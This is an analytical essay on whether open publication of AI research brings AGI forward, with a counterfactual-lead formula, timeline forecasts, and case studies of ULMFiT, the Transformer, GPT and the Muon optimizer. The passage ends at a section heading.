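# Does Publishing AI Research Openly Speed Up AGI by Accident?

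## The question and how an acceleration is counted

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually open. University groups and companies post their papers for free, often before peer review, and many also release the code, the data or the finished model. Most researchers regard at least part of this as a duty. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading conferences and found that 84% believed researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% believed the same of the trained model.

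Anyone can read openly published AI research, including the frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most people who publish AI research have other aims, such as training a model on a small budget, finding out why one fails, or finishing a doctorate. Their work may still bring AGI closer, and people who worry about its risks would rather have more time to prepare. The question is whether publishing this work makes AGI arrive earlier than it otherwise would, and by how much.

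### The argument and two replies

The argument has three steps. A researcher with an aim other than speeding up AGI publishes a method, tool or finding. Staff at frontier laboratories read it, try it and build it into their own systems. Those laboratories then reach AGI sooner than they would have without it, even if nobody intended that.

Few people dispute that the laboratories read what others publish. Anson Ho writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that the big ones "still follow the academic literature". The words "sooner than they would have done" are harder to test, because they compare the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Both standard replies are objections to that comparison.

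One reply is that someone else would soon have found the same thing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe a version of this argument from debates about misuse, which holds that another group will probably build and release a technology anyway if the motivation to develop it is strong enough. The argument also applies here because many groups work on the same problems with the same tools. If a rival would have posted a result in March, posting it in January gives the frontier a head start of at most two months. The length of that head start is the counterfactual lead.

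Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should leave this consideration out of their decisions and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists the same consideration first among the "dangerous arguments" for advancing what AI can do. These objections have force, but they change which comparison matters, not the calculation for a single paper. If the whole field held back, the rival's March paper would not appear either, and the lead would last until a frontier laboratory worked the result out for itself. That could take much longer than two months, so adding up small leads paper by paper may understate the effect of a norm of openness.

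The other reply is that publication mostly helps those behind the frontier to catch up. They do catch up quickly: Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models free to download have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But Epoch AI also points out that laboratories with a great deal of computing power can copy ideas from those with little, especially when the smaller laboratories publish their models. And if a technique helps both equally, a laboratory with ten times the computing power keeps that tenfold advantage. The reply holds best where the leading laboratories already had the result in private, since they then learn nothing new from its publication.

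### Training a model, and what there is to share

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train one in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting model has broad knowledge but tends not to answer questions helpfully. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as good answers to users' requests or problems whose solutions a program can score. In *A new old kind of R&D lab*, Howard (2023) traces this use of fine-tuning in today's popular models to a published method called ULMFiT.

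Training takes computing power, or compute, which developers count in arithmetic operations. They can get a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, with a new network design, a better procedure for adjusting the weights, or cleaner data. Efficiency gains of this kind are called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually measure them by the compute they save. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that in image recognition, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a standard test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022 because of better algorithms. Together with cheaper chips, these improvements cut the cost of training to that score from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

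A laboratory's effective compute is the compute it has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If it adopts a method twice as efficient, it can train a model that would previously have needed twice as many chips. This is how a published idea could move the date of AGI. Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that fast enough progress of this kind would let frontier laboratories build AGI with much less compute than today's methods need, and so perhaps much sooner.

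What a reader gains depends on what the researcher shares. A paper describes the idea, but readers still have to write the program, find the settings that make it work and pay for the training. Code saves them the programming and much of the search for settings, but they still need data and compute. Weights are the finished model. Anyone with the hardware to run it has the capability at once, without paying for the original training, and can fine-tune it for a small fraction of that cost. Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can take back released weights. Researchers can also delay a release or restrict who receives it.

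Releasing model weights does the most to increase the number of people who can use a capability, and publishing papers does the least. The order may be reversed for the date of AGI, because a frontier laboratory usually has a better model than any it could download but may lack an idea that a paper can explain in a few pages.

Much of the debate about withholding AI research has been about misuse. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the full model eight months later. Acceleration is a separate concern, because competent engineers can cause it just by doing their jobs well.

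### Date, spread and race

A publication can change when the first laboratory reaches AGI, how many laboratories can build it, and how hard they race one another. It can change one of these without changing the others, though people often argue about them as if they were a single effect.

Pilz and colleagues have a simple model that separates when a level of performance is first reached from how widely it spreads. In the model, performance depends on the compute budget and the efficiency of the methods. When efficiency improves, more actors can reach a given level of performance because it requires a smaller budget (the access effect). Each actor can also reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a method halves the compute that training requires. A university group can now train a model that used to require twice its budget. The leading company, with a budget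 a thousand times larger, can also train a model that used to require twice its own budget, and no one has built that model before. More groups reach the old level, but the leader stays ahead. The leader loses ground only under special conditions, such as when performance has a ceiling and the leader is already close to it.

Publishing a method directly changes the date of AGI only if the leader gains from it. If the leader was already using the method privately, publishing it widens access without changing the date. People disagree about whether wider access is harmful. Jeremy Howard, co-inventor of ULMFiT, wrote in a thread reproduced by Willison (2026) that people should open up and democratise even AI self-improvement, because the danger lies in a single company holding it.

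In a race, a laboratory with rivals close behind has reason to spend more and test less, which is the core of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness. A publication may also attract investors without teaching leading laboratories anything technical. One commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is a way of fine-tuning models on human judgements) guessed that 2–5% more total investment in AI would bring AGI one to two weeks nearer. This is only a guess, but it measures the acceleration in calendar time, which is the right unit.

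### A measure in years

To estimate roughly how publication affects the date of AGI, suppose that AGI arrives when the frontier's effective compute passes a fixed threshold. Nobody knows of such a threshold, but this simplification makes the reasoning checkable. Let this compute grow by a factor of g each year, and let a published result multiply it by m. Let L be the counterfactual lead, meaning how many years later the laboratories would have had the same result without publication.

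Ordinary growth takes ln m / ln g years to multiply effective compute by m, because that is the t for which g^t = m. Adopting the result therefore puts a laboratory that many years ahead of its old schedule. The lead ends after L years, when laboratories in the world without the publication get the result too. Their effective compute then jumps by the same factor, and the two schedules coincide from that point on.

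So the publication moves AGI directly only if the frontier crosses the threshold inside that window of L years. It then brings the date forward by no more than ln m / ln g, which is all the result is worth. Nor can it gain more than L, because by the end of the window the other world has the result and crosses as well. In short:

direct advance ≤ the smaller of L and ln m / ln g

and the direct advance is zero if AGI arrives after others would have found the result.

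If a result doubles effective compute (m = 2) when effective compute is growing fourfold a year (g = 4), it is worth ln m / ln g, or half a year of growth. If others would have found it three months later (L = 0.25), the direct advance is at most three months. If AGI is still ten years off, the direct advance is zero, because others would have found the result long before then.

The effect lasts beyond the window only if it compounds. During the lead, laboratories may use the result to develop further methods, or products that pay for more chips, and keep those gains after everyone else has caught up. If the lead lasts L years and c is the share of frontier progress in that period that built on the result, then without the early result the frontier would be roughly c × L years further back. With a lead of one year (L = 1) and a share of one twentieth (c = 0.05), the lasting advance is 0.05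 years, or about 18 days.

The second formula is looser than the first. It can overstate the effect, because researchers without the result would surely have made some progress on something else. But it can also understate the effect if early gains speed up later ones, for instance by producing AI that helps with AI research.

These numbers are illustrative, but there is some evidence on the sizes of m and g. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out one component at a time in a small Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes they tested affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate estimates predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design,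 the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The gain from a published technique therefore depends on what a laboratory already uses.

A saving of 20%, in the sense of m = 1.2, is worth at most seven weeks when g is 4. Most papers offer the frontier less than that, though a very few offer far more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, which is over three years of growth at g = 4. For a result of that size, the lead L limits the acceleration, which therefore depends on how soon someone else would have thought of it.

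They also found that the Transformer's advantage widened as compute increased, so the best-funded laboratories gained most from it. They estimate by extrapolation that the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. The estimate is based on models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it spans five orders of magnitude of compute. Even so, the finding weakens the idea that progress is a steady accumulation of small published tricks.

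A value of 4 for g is probably too low. Spending on compute alone is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and algorithmic progress adds to that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the cost of running open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025, as cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's best guess, which includes better data and fine-tuning, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so the rate is very uncertain.

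In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland combined 4.5-fold annual growth in compute with about 6.3-fold annual growth from software, which together multiply effective compute by about 28 a year. At that pace, a contribution that doubles effective compute saves two and a half months instead of six, because the frontier would have covered the same ground sooner without it.

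The remaining quantities, L and c, are not available from any survey of models. They have to come from historical evidence of who was about to publish the same thing, how long outsiders took to reproduce a method its inventors kept secret, and what laboratories built on the work they borrowed.

### How near AGI may be

The formula gives zero when AGI is far enough away, so the result depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. As of late 2026, AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

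Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is if anything more demanding than AGI as defined above.

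Others expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. These dates are later than other forecasts partly because the survey defines AGI strictly. The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

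Part of it may be underestimation. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, succeeding 80% of the time. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it the most. This favours the earlier dates, but a forecast of 2027 that relies so heavily on one estimate of one company's speed could easily be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects reactions to that forecast from many sceptics as well as from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

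If AGI comes in 2050, the direct advance from almost any paper published today is zero, because others would have found the result decades before then. The paper could still affect the date only through compounding. If AGI comes at the end of 2027, a result that others would have needed more than a year to find would not otherwise have been available in time, so the paper's direct effect can be as large as the formula allows. The time gained or lost also matters more, because three months is a quarter of the year that would remain for safety work and legislation, but only about one per cent of the wait until 2050.

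Fast progress also has effects that make the acceleration smaller. If the frontier's pace doubles, raising g from 4 to 16, a doubling of effective compute is worth three months instead of six. Laboratories with automated researchers would presumably also rediscover an unpublished result sooner, which would shorten L.

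## ULMFiT and the Transformer: what GPT took from published work

In June 2018, OpenAI released its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer), the ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was already aiming at AGI, but GPT combined two published methods that had narrower purposes. Researchers at Google had designed the Transformer to translate between languages, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had designed ULMFiT to sort documents into categories without much data or hardware. Because OpenAI named its sources and several other groups published similar ideas at about the same time, we can estimate how much longer GPT would have taken without those two methods.

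### A network built for translation

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the Transformer in June 2017. At the time, most translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Because these networks must finish each word before starting the next, they waste much of the power of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. They also struggle to connect words that are far apart, because information can be lost at each step in between.

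Researchers had already eased the second problem with attention, a mechanism that lets a network look directly at any other word. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. Their network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a whole sentence at once:

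Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, softmax converts scores into weights, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that the network can barely learn. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics chips (GPUs) do very quickly, and it processes all the words at once.

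The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier system. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The network also did well at parsing English sentences. Vaswani and colleagues released their code and said they planned to extend the network to images, audio and video.

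The Transformer's decoder was easy to reuse as a language model. The Transformer has an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. During training the decoder has no access to later words, so it has to predict each word from the ones before it. A language model does the same, so the decoder can serve as one without the encoder. Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also co-written the Transformer paper, published a decoder-only version for generating Wikipedia articles, and OpenAI used that design for GPT.

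### A classifier for people with little data

By 2018, few people working on image recognition trained a network from scratch. They took one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it for their own task. Most language researchers still started from scratch for each task, which required a lot of labelled text and often days of training. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) set out to bring the fine-tuning approach to language. Howard had co-founded fast.ai, which offers free AI courses and software, and Ruder was working on a doctorate in Ireland.

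ULMFiT has three steps:

1. Train a language model on general text. Howard and Ruder used 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Continue training it to predict the next word, but now on text from the task at hand, such as film reviews. This step needs no labels.
3. Add two small layers on top and train the network to classify, using labelled examples.

In the later steps, the network may forget what it learned from Wikipedia. To prevent this, Howard and Ruder changed the lower layers less than the upper ones, dividing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by 2.6 for every layer down. They also raised the rate briefly at the start of training and then lowered it slowly. In the third step, they trained only the top layer first, then added the others one by one.

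The model was a small recurrent network called AWD-LSTM, with about 24 million parameters, which Stephen Merity and colleagues had published the year before. Howard told Tim Scarfe in the 2026 interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* that the first step took about eight hours on a single gaming GPU. The Wikipedia collection also came from Merity, so ULMFiT depended on open publication as much as GPT later did.

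Howard and Ruder tested ULMFiT on six sets of text. In their abstract they report that it cut errors by 18–24% on the majority of them, but in their results only three of the six fall in that range. Errors fell by 2% and 5% on two others, and the test on the last was too small to show a significant difference. More strikingly, with 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews.

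Howard and Ruder had everyday uses in mind for ULMFiT. Their introduction for lay readers, *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018), lists finding documents relevant to a legal case, spotting spam and offensive comments, and sorting product reviews. They also hoped to help people working in languages with little labelled text. They gave away the code and the trained models.

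Howard has said in interviews since ChatGPT's release that he had wondered for nearly thirty years whether a machine that absorbed enough text could appear intelligent, and that he chose Wikipedia because predicting its sentences would require knowledge of the world. This is not just hindsight, since he and Ruder wrote in their 2018 introduction that a good language model needs "a lot of world knowledge". But they proposed using that knowledge to classify documents.

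### What OpenAI changed

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined the two methods in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They replaced ULMFiT's recurrent network with a twelve-layer Transformer decoder, and Wikipedia with more than 7,000 unpublished books, whose long continuous passages helped the model learn to connect distant pieces of text. Pre-training took a month on eight GPUs. If Howard's recollection is right, that is about 700 times as many GPU-hours as ULMFiT needed, though it still ran on one machine.

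GPT's fine-tuning was also simpler than ULMFiT's. It kept a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls, but not the separate rates for each layer or the gradual unfreezing of layers. The GPT paper listed ULMFiT among methods that use "intricate learning schemes". GPT also had no separate second step. Instead, the model kept predicting the next word as a secondary objective while training on labelled examples, and this objective had half the weight of the main one. Adding this objective made almost no difference on average.

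A more important change was that the model could handle a wider range of tasks than ULMFiT, which classified documents. Radford and colleagues found a way to write many kinds of problem as strings of text. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each possible answer, ran each combination through the model and compared the results. One network could then answer questions, judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, or decide whether one statement followed from another. The model set new records on 9 of 12 tests.

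They also measured how much each ingredient contributed, using an average score over eight tests:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full GPT | 74.7 |
| Recurrent network in place of the Transformer | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 |

Removing pre-training lowered GPT's score by 14.8 points, while removing the Transformer lowered it by 5.6. At this size, pre-training, which GPT shared with ULMFiT, mattered more than the Transformer, which it took from Google. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the balance probably shifted later.

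### Howard's account of Radford

Howard believes that GPT would not have happened when it did without ULMFiT. In a 2023 Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of Finetuning*, he described a call he had arranged between Alec Radford, GPT's lead author, and a New York Times reporter, who asked how GPT came about. By Howard's account, Radford replied that he had been "pretty sure that pre-training on a general large corpus wouldn't work" and so had not tried it. Then he read the ULMFiT paper, saw that it did work, and did the same thing on a larger scale.

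These are Radford's words as Howard remembered them years later, and the story flatters Howard. When he told it again in the *Pytorch Con Fireside Chat with Jeremy Howard and Anna Tong* (2025), he left out the doubt in the earlier version and said only that Radford saw the work and thought it would do very well.

OpenAI's statements from 2018 confirm that ULMFiT influenced GPT, but not that Radford changed his mind. OpenAI's announcement of GPT said that the work "extends ULMFiT", and Radford and colleagues named ULMFiT in their paper as one of the two closest earlier methods. Radford's announcement on Twitter, which one of the podcast's hosts read out to Howard, listed ULMFiT as one of three inspirations, along with CoVe and ELMo, which also reused pre-trained networks. Neither the paper nor the two announcements mention that Radford had expected the approach to fail.

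Still, the doubt is easy to believe. Howard and Ruder cite a 2016 study by Mou and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning failed to carry over between unrelated language tasks. Howard says the language researchers he consulted all told him it would not work, and that Merity was sceptical too. OpenAI's previous work is also consistent with that doubt. Its *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network that was trained on Amazon reviews and learned to tell praise from complaint. The network then matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples, but the main test was on film reviews, so the training text was already close to the task. Howard and Ruder cited this research as evidence that language models pick up sentiment, so OpenAI was taking up an idea it had helped to start.

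If Howard's version is right, OpenAI mainly learned from ULMFiT that general pre-training works, and it used little of the detailed technique and presumably none of the code. The acceleration is therefore hard to prevent by holding back software or weights, because Radford could have learned what he needed from the abstract alone.

### Does every popular model rest on ULMFiT?

When Howard launched his company Answer.AI in December 2023, he wrote that ULMFiT is the basis of all popular language models, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These models do share ULMFiT's general pattern of training on broad text first and then on more specific data. Howard says ChatGPT follows his three steps, except that the second uses instructions and answers instead of film reviews, and the third uses human judgements of ChatGPT's replies instead of labels.

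But the match is loose, because ULMFiT's second step is more next-word prediction on unlabelled text, which familiarises the model with a subject. The ULMFiT paper doesn't include training on instructions, which uses worked examples to teach the model how to behave. Nor does it include learning from human judgements, a different kind of training in which the model produces replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

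ULMFiT also wasn't the first to fine-tune a pre-trained language model. Dai and Le did it at Google more than two years earlier, in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They trained a recurrent network to predict the next word, or to reproduce a passage it had just read, and then fine-tuned the whole network to classify text. Howard and Ruder credit them with proposing the idea, and Howard admits he was "scooped a little bit", but he argues that they missed the crucial point, which was to pre-train on general text.

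Howard and Ruder's measurements support this only in part, because pre-training on general text helped most where labelled examples were scarce. On a set of 5,500 questions, pre-training on Wikipedia nearly halved the error rate, from 10.7% to 5.7%. On film reviews, which were more plentiful, it lowered the rate only from 5.6% to 5.0%. Dai and Le's language model had an error rate of 7.6% on the same kind of reviews, so most of the improvement over that model came from a better network and more careful fine-tuning.

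Other papers besides Dai and Le's came close. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le trained two language models on separate collections of text, one for each side of a task such as translation, and used the weights as the starting point for the full system. CoVe, from 2017, reused part of a network trained on 7 million pairs of translated sentences. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used language models trained on about a billion words. CoVe and ELMo supplied fixed features to a separate network for each task, whereas ULMFiT and GPT adapted the entire model.

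| Date | Work | Pre-training text | How it reached new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Dai and Le | Mostly text from the same or a related task | Fine-tuning the whole network |
| April 2017 | OpenAI, sentiment neuron | Amazon reviews | A simple classifier on top |
| 2017 | CoVe | 7 million translated sentence pairs | Fixed features |
| January 2018 | Howard and Ruder, ULMFiT | 103 million words of Wikipedia | Fine-tuning the whole network |
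| February 2018 | ELMo | About a billion words | Fixed features |
| June 2018 | Radford and colleagues, GPT | More than 7,000 books | Fine-tuning the whole network |
| October 2018 | BERT | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Fine-tuning the whole network |

People in the field disagree on the line of descent. In *Generalized Language Models*, Lilian Weng of OpenAI credits ULMFiT with being the first to explore pre-training plus fine-tuning, which overlooks Dai and Le. Google's Devlin, BERT's lead author, goes from Dai and Le to ELMo to GPT in his lecture slides on the history. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder more generously presents ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT as parts of one shift, from pre-training a network's first layer to pre-training all of it.

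Ruder's description seems the fairest. ULMFiT was one of GPT's two closest ancestors, and the first of these methods to fine-tune a whole language model trained on general text. But calling it the basis of every modern language model credits one paper with what at least five groups were working towards. Howard no longer thinks the three steps are right. He now recommends mixing every kind of data from the start and gradually raising its quality, so that the model never switches abruptly from one kind to another.

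### How long the lead was

In the shortest-delay case, GPT might have arrived on time even if Howard and Ruder had never published ULMFiT. Radford also named ELMo as an inspiration, and ELMo had shown that language models trained on general text improve results on many tasks. Shibata (2018), in the slides *BERT*, dates ELMo to February 2018, a month after ULMFiT, and Devlin dates it to 2017. Anyone who had read both ELMo and Dai and Le could have combined their ideas.

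The longest gap was the 26 months between Dai and Le's paper and ULMFiT. Google had the method, the staff and the chips throughout, but published nothing quite like ULMFiT. Evidently, people can believe for a long time that something won't work if nobody tests it. But a delay that long was unlikely after 2017, because the Transformer was available, recurrent language models had become much better, and more groups were working on pre-training.

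Four months after GPT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced another pre-trained Transformer in *BERT*. It scored 80.5 to GPT's 72.8 on a standard set of language tests. Their main change was to hide 15% of the words at random and have the model fill them in using the text on both sides. They had read the GPT paper, and they made their smaller model the same size as GPT, about 110 million parameters, so that they could compare the two. They described the designs as nearly identical apart from which words each position can see. The four months therefore show how fast Google could respond to GPT, and an independent discovery might have taken longer.

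Without ULMFiT, progress would therefore plausibly have been delayed by between zero and about twelve months, most likely three to six. Hardware would not have held anyone back, since many universities could have run eight GPUs for a month.

The Transformer's lead is harder to estimate because no rival published an equivalent. Vaswani and colleagues list three other designs that aimed to avoid word-by-word processing, and several earlier uses of attention within a single sentence. The parts were available and other people wanted the same result, which suggests a lead of perhaps six months to three years. If Google had kept the design private, it would still have benefited, and only outsiders such as OpenAI would have had to wait.

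AGI did not arrive in 2018 or 2019, so neither paper brought it forward directly. By the second formula in the previous section, any lasting effect is the lead multiplied by the share of frontier progress during the lead that built on the paper. If ULMFiT's lead was four months and half of that progress built on it, the lasting advance is two months. A one-year lead would make it six months, and no lead would make it zero. For the Transformer, the same share gives a lasting advance of three to eighteen months.

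The share of one half is a guess, and the results are probably too high. OpenAI noted in 2018 that GPT had used only ordinary hardware and a few thousand books, and that there was plenty of room to use more of both. Chips would have kept improving during the delay, so a laboratory that found the idea late could have started with a larger model and made up some of the lost time.

On the other hand, ULMFiT's lead was short only because its rivals published too. Radford could have learned the same thing from ELMo because it was public. Without open publication, he would have had none of ELMo, CoVe, Dai and Le's method or the Transformer, and OpenAI would have had to rediscover most of GPT's parts itself, which could well have taken several years. So the case offers some reassurance to a researcher deciding whether to publish a single paper, but it also suggests that the habit of publishing brought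 GPT forward by much more than any one paper did.

### Howard's case for spreading the technology

When Howard launched Answer.AI, he said the company was "not working on building AGI". It aimed to make good use of existing models, for example by fine-tuning small ones and solving problems too minor for the big laboratories to pursue. It started with $10 million from an investment firm and kept fast.ai's mission of making AI accessible to more people. Howard and his wife, Rachel Thomas, had founded fast.ai because they feared that only a very small part of society would control and understand one of the most important technologies in history.

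In the same announcement, Howard claims that ULMFiT underlies ChatGPT and Gemini. If that is true, he has already done more for the companies building AGI than most of their employees, without working on AGI himself. He does not discuss there whether Answer.AI's research, which includes open training software, might help them again. He has, however, judged some of his other work by whether it would have happened without him. He told Latent Space in an interview that he was not proud of FastMail, an email company he founded, partly because synchronised email would probably have come along anyway.

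He argues for openness because he thinks distributing power is safer than concentrating it. In the 2025 conversation, he told Forbes reporter Anna Tong that new technologies such as writing and the printing press have given people power, and that each time some group has said the new power was too dangerous for the public and should stay with the rich and powerful. He doesn't think the rich and powerful are the people who can best be trusted with it, and he thinks they could destroy democracy if they alone had the best AI. In his view, most people are good, and if everyone has the technology, they can use it to defend themselves against the few who misuse it.

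Tong objected that frontier models now need enormous amounts of compute, which most people will never have. Howard answered that countries had faced this problem before with power stations and telephone lines, and that governments had stepped in to make sure everyone had some access. He also pointed to China, whose companies were then releasing the best open models.

The history of ULMFiT gives Tong's objection some support. Howard wanted a method for people without big computers, and many of them used it. But a company with more hardware also took the idea and, according to Howard, Radford said "it worked even better". Howard told Latent Space that he later left language research for some years, partly because he didn't have a large set of computers for fine-tuning huge Transformers. In 2023 he still thought control by a small elite was likely, though he believed fast.ai had made it a little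 less so.

His argument also does not address when AGI will arrive. People who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI can accept an earlier AGI in exchange for wider access. But wider access does not protect against AI that nobody can control, and the lost months matter more to people who fear that outcome. Howard seems to think it is unlikely. He told Tong that he did not think it "terribly likely" that AI would take over all work, and he told Scarfe in 2026 that language models cannot go beyond the range of their training data. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research is a reason to be less confident than he is.

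## Muon, FlashAttention and PyTorch: open training tools

OpenAI took an idea from ULMFiT rather than any code, so ULMFiT's effect on GPT is hard to measure. Training tools are easier to study because engineers can train the same model with and without a tool and compare the cost. Many companies also name their training tools in technical reports.

Muon is the best-documented recent case. It is an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By 2026, companies were using it on models more than ten thousand times larger.

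### How Muon changes an update

After each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how much the model's error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a small distance against its gradient. For about a decade, most developers have instead used Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

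Adam treats the weights as one long list. But most of a Transformer's weights belong to matrices, tables that turn one list of numbers into another, and Muon makes use of that structure. For each matrix it does the following:

1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier ones: M ← 0.95M + G.
2. Divide M by its overall size, and call the result X.
3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, and repeat this five times. Jordan chose a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
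4. Multiply X by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

Muon differs from other optimizers in its third step. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. Jordan noticed that in ordinary updates a few directions have nearly all the strength, so the model hardly learns from the others, and he suspected that some of those others matter. Ideally, an optimizer would keep the directions and set every strength to one. Doing this exactly is slow on a GPU, so step 3 approximates it with a formula that keeps the directions and changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. After five rounds, a direction of strength 0.5 ends up at about 0.77 and one of strength 0.01 at about 0.70, which reduces the ratio between them from fifty to one to about 1.1 to one.

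The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and it adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a typical training run. Muon also saves memory because it stores one running sum per weight, while Adam stores two averages. It works only on the matrices inside the network, so developers still use AdamW for the input and output layers and for weights that do not form a matrix.

### The contest

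In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published code that trained a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a race in which contestants must reach the same prediction error on the same web text with the same hardware, and publish their code.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
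| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| August 2026 | 1 minute 14 seconds |

The autumn 2025 time comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the latest time comes from the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026).

Muon accounts for only a small part of this. When Jordan switched from AdamW to Muon in October 2024, training became 1.35 times as fast. On its own, that would have cut training time from the original 45 minutes to 33. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the switch improved learning per piece of text by more than 30% and added less than 3% to running time.

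The contest's main contribution was reliable evidence about optimizers. Researchers had proposed many replacements for Adam, but hardly anyone used them because the published comparisons were unreliable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate made a commonly used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore look up to twice as fast as a badly tuned AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned one. In the contest, anyone who thought AdamW had lost only because it was badly tuned could tune it better, put it back and take the record. Nobody did so in the next twelve records, which seven different people set.

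### From 124 million parameters to 1.6 trillion

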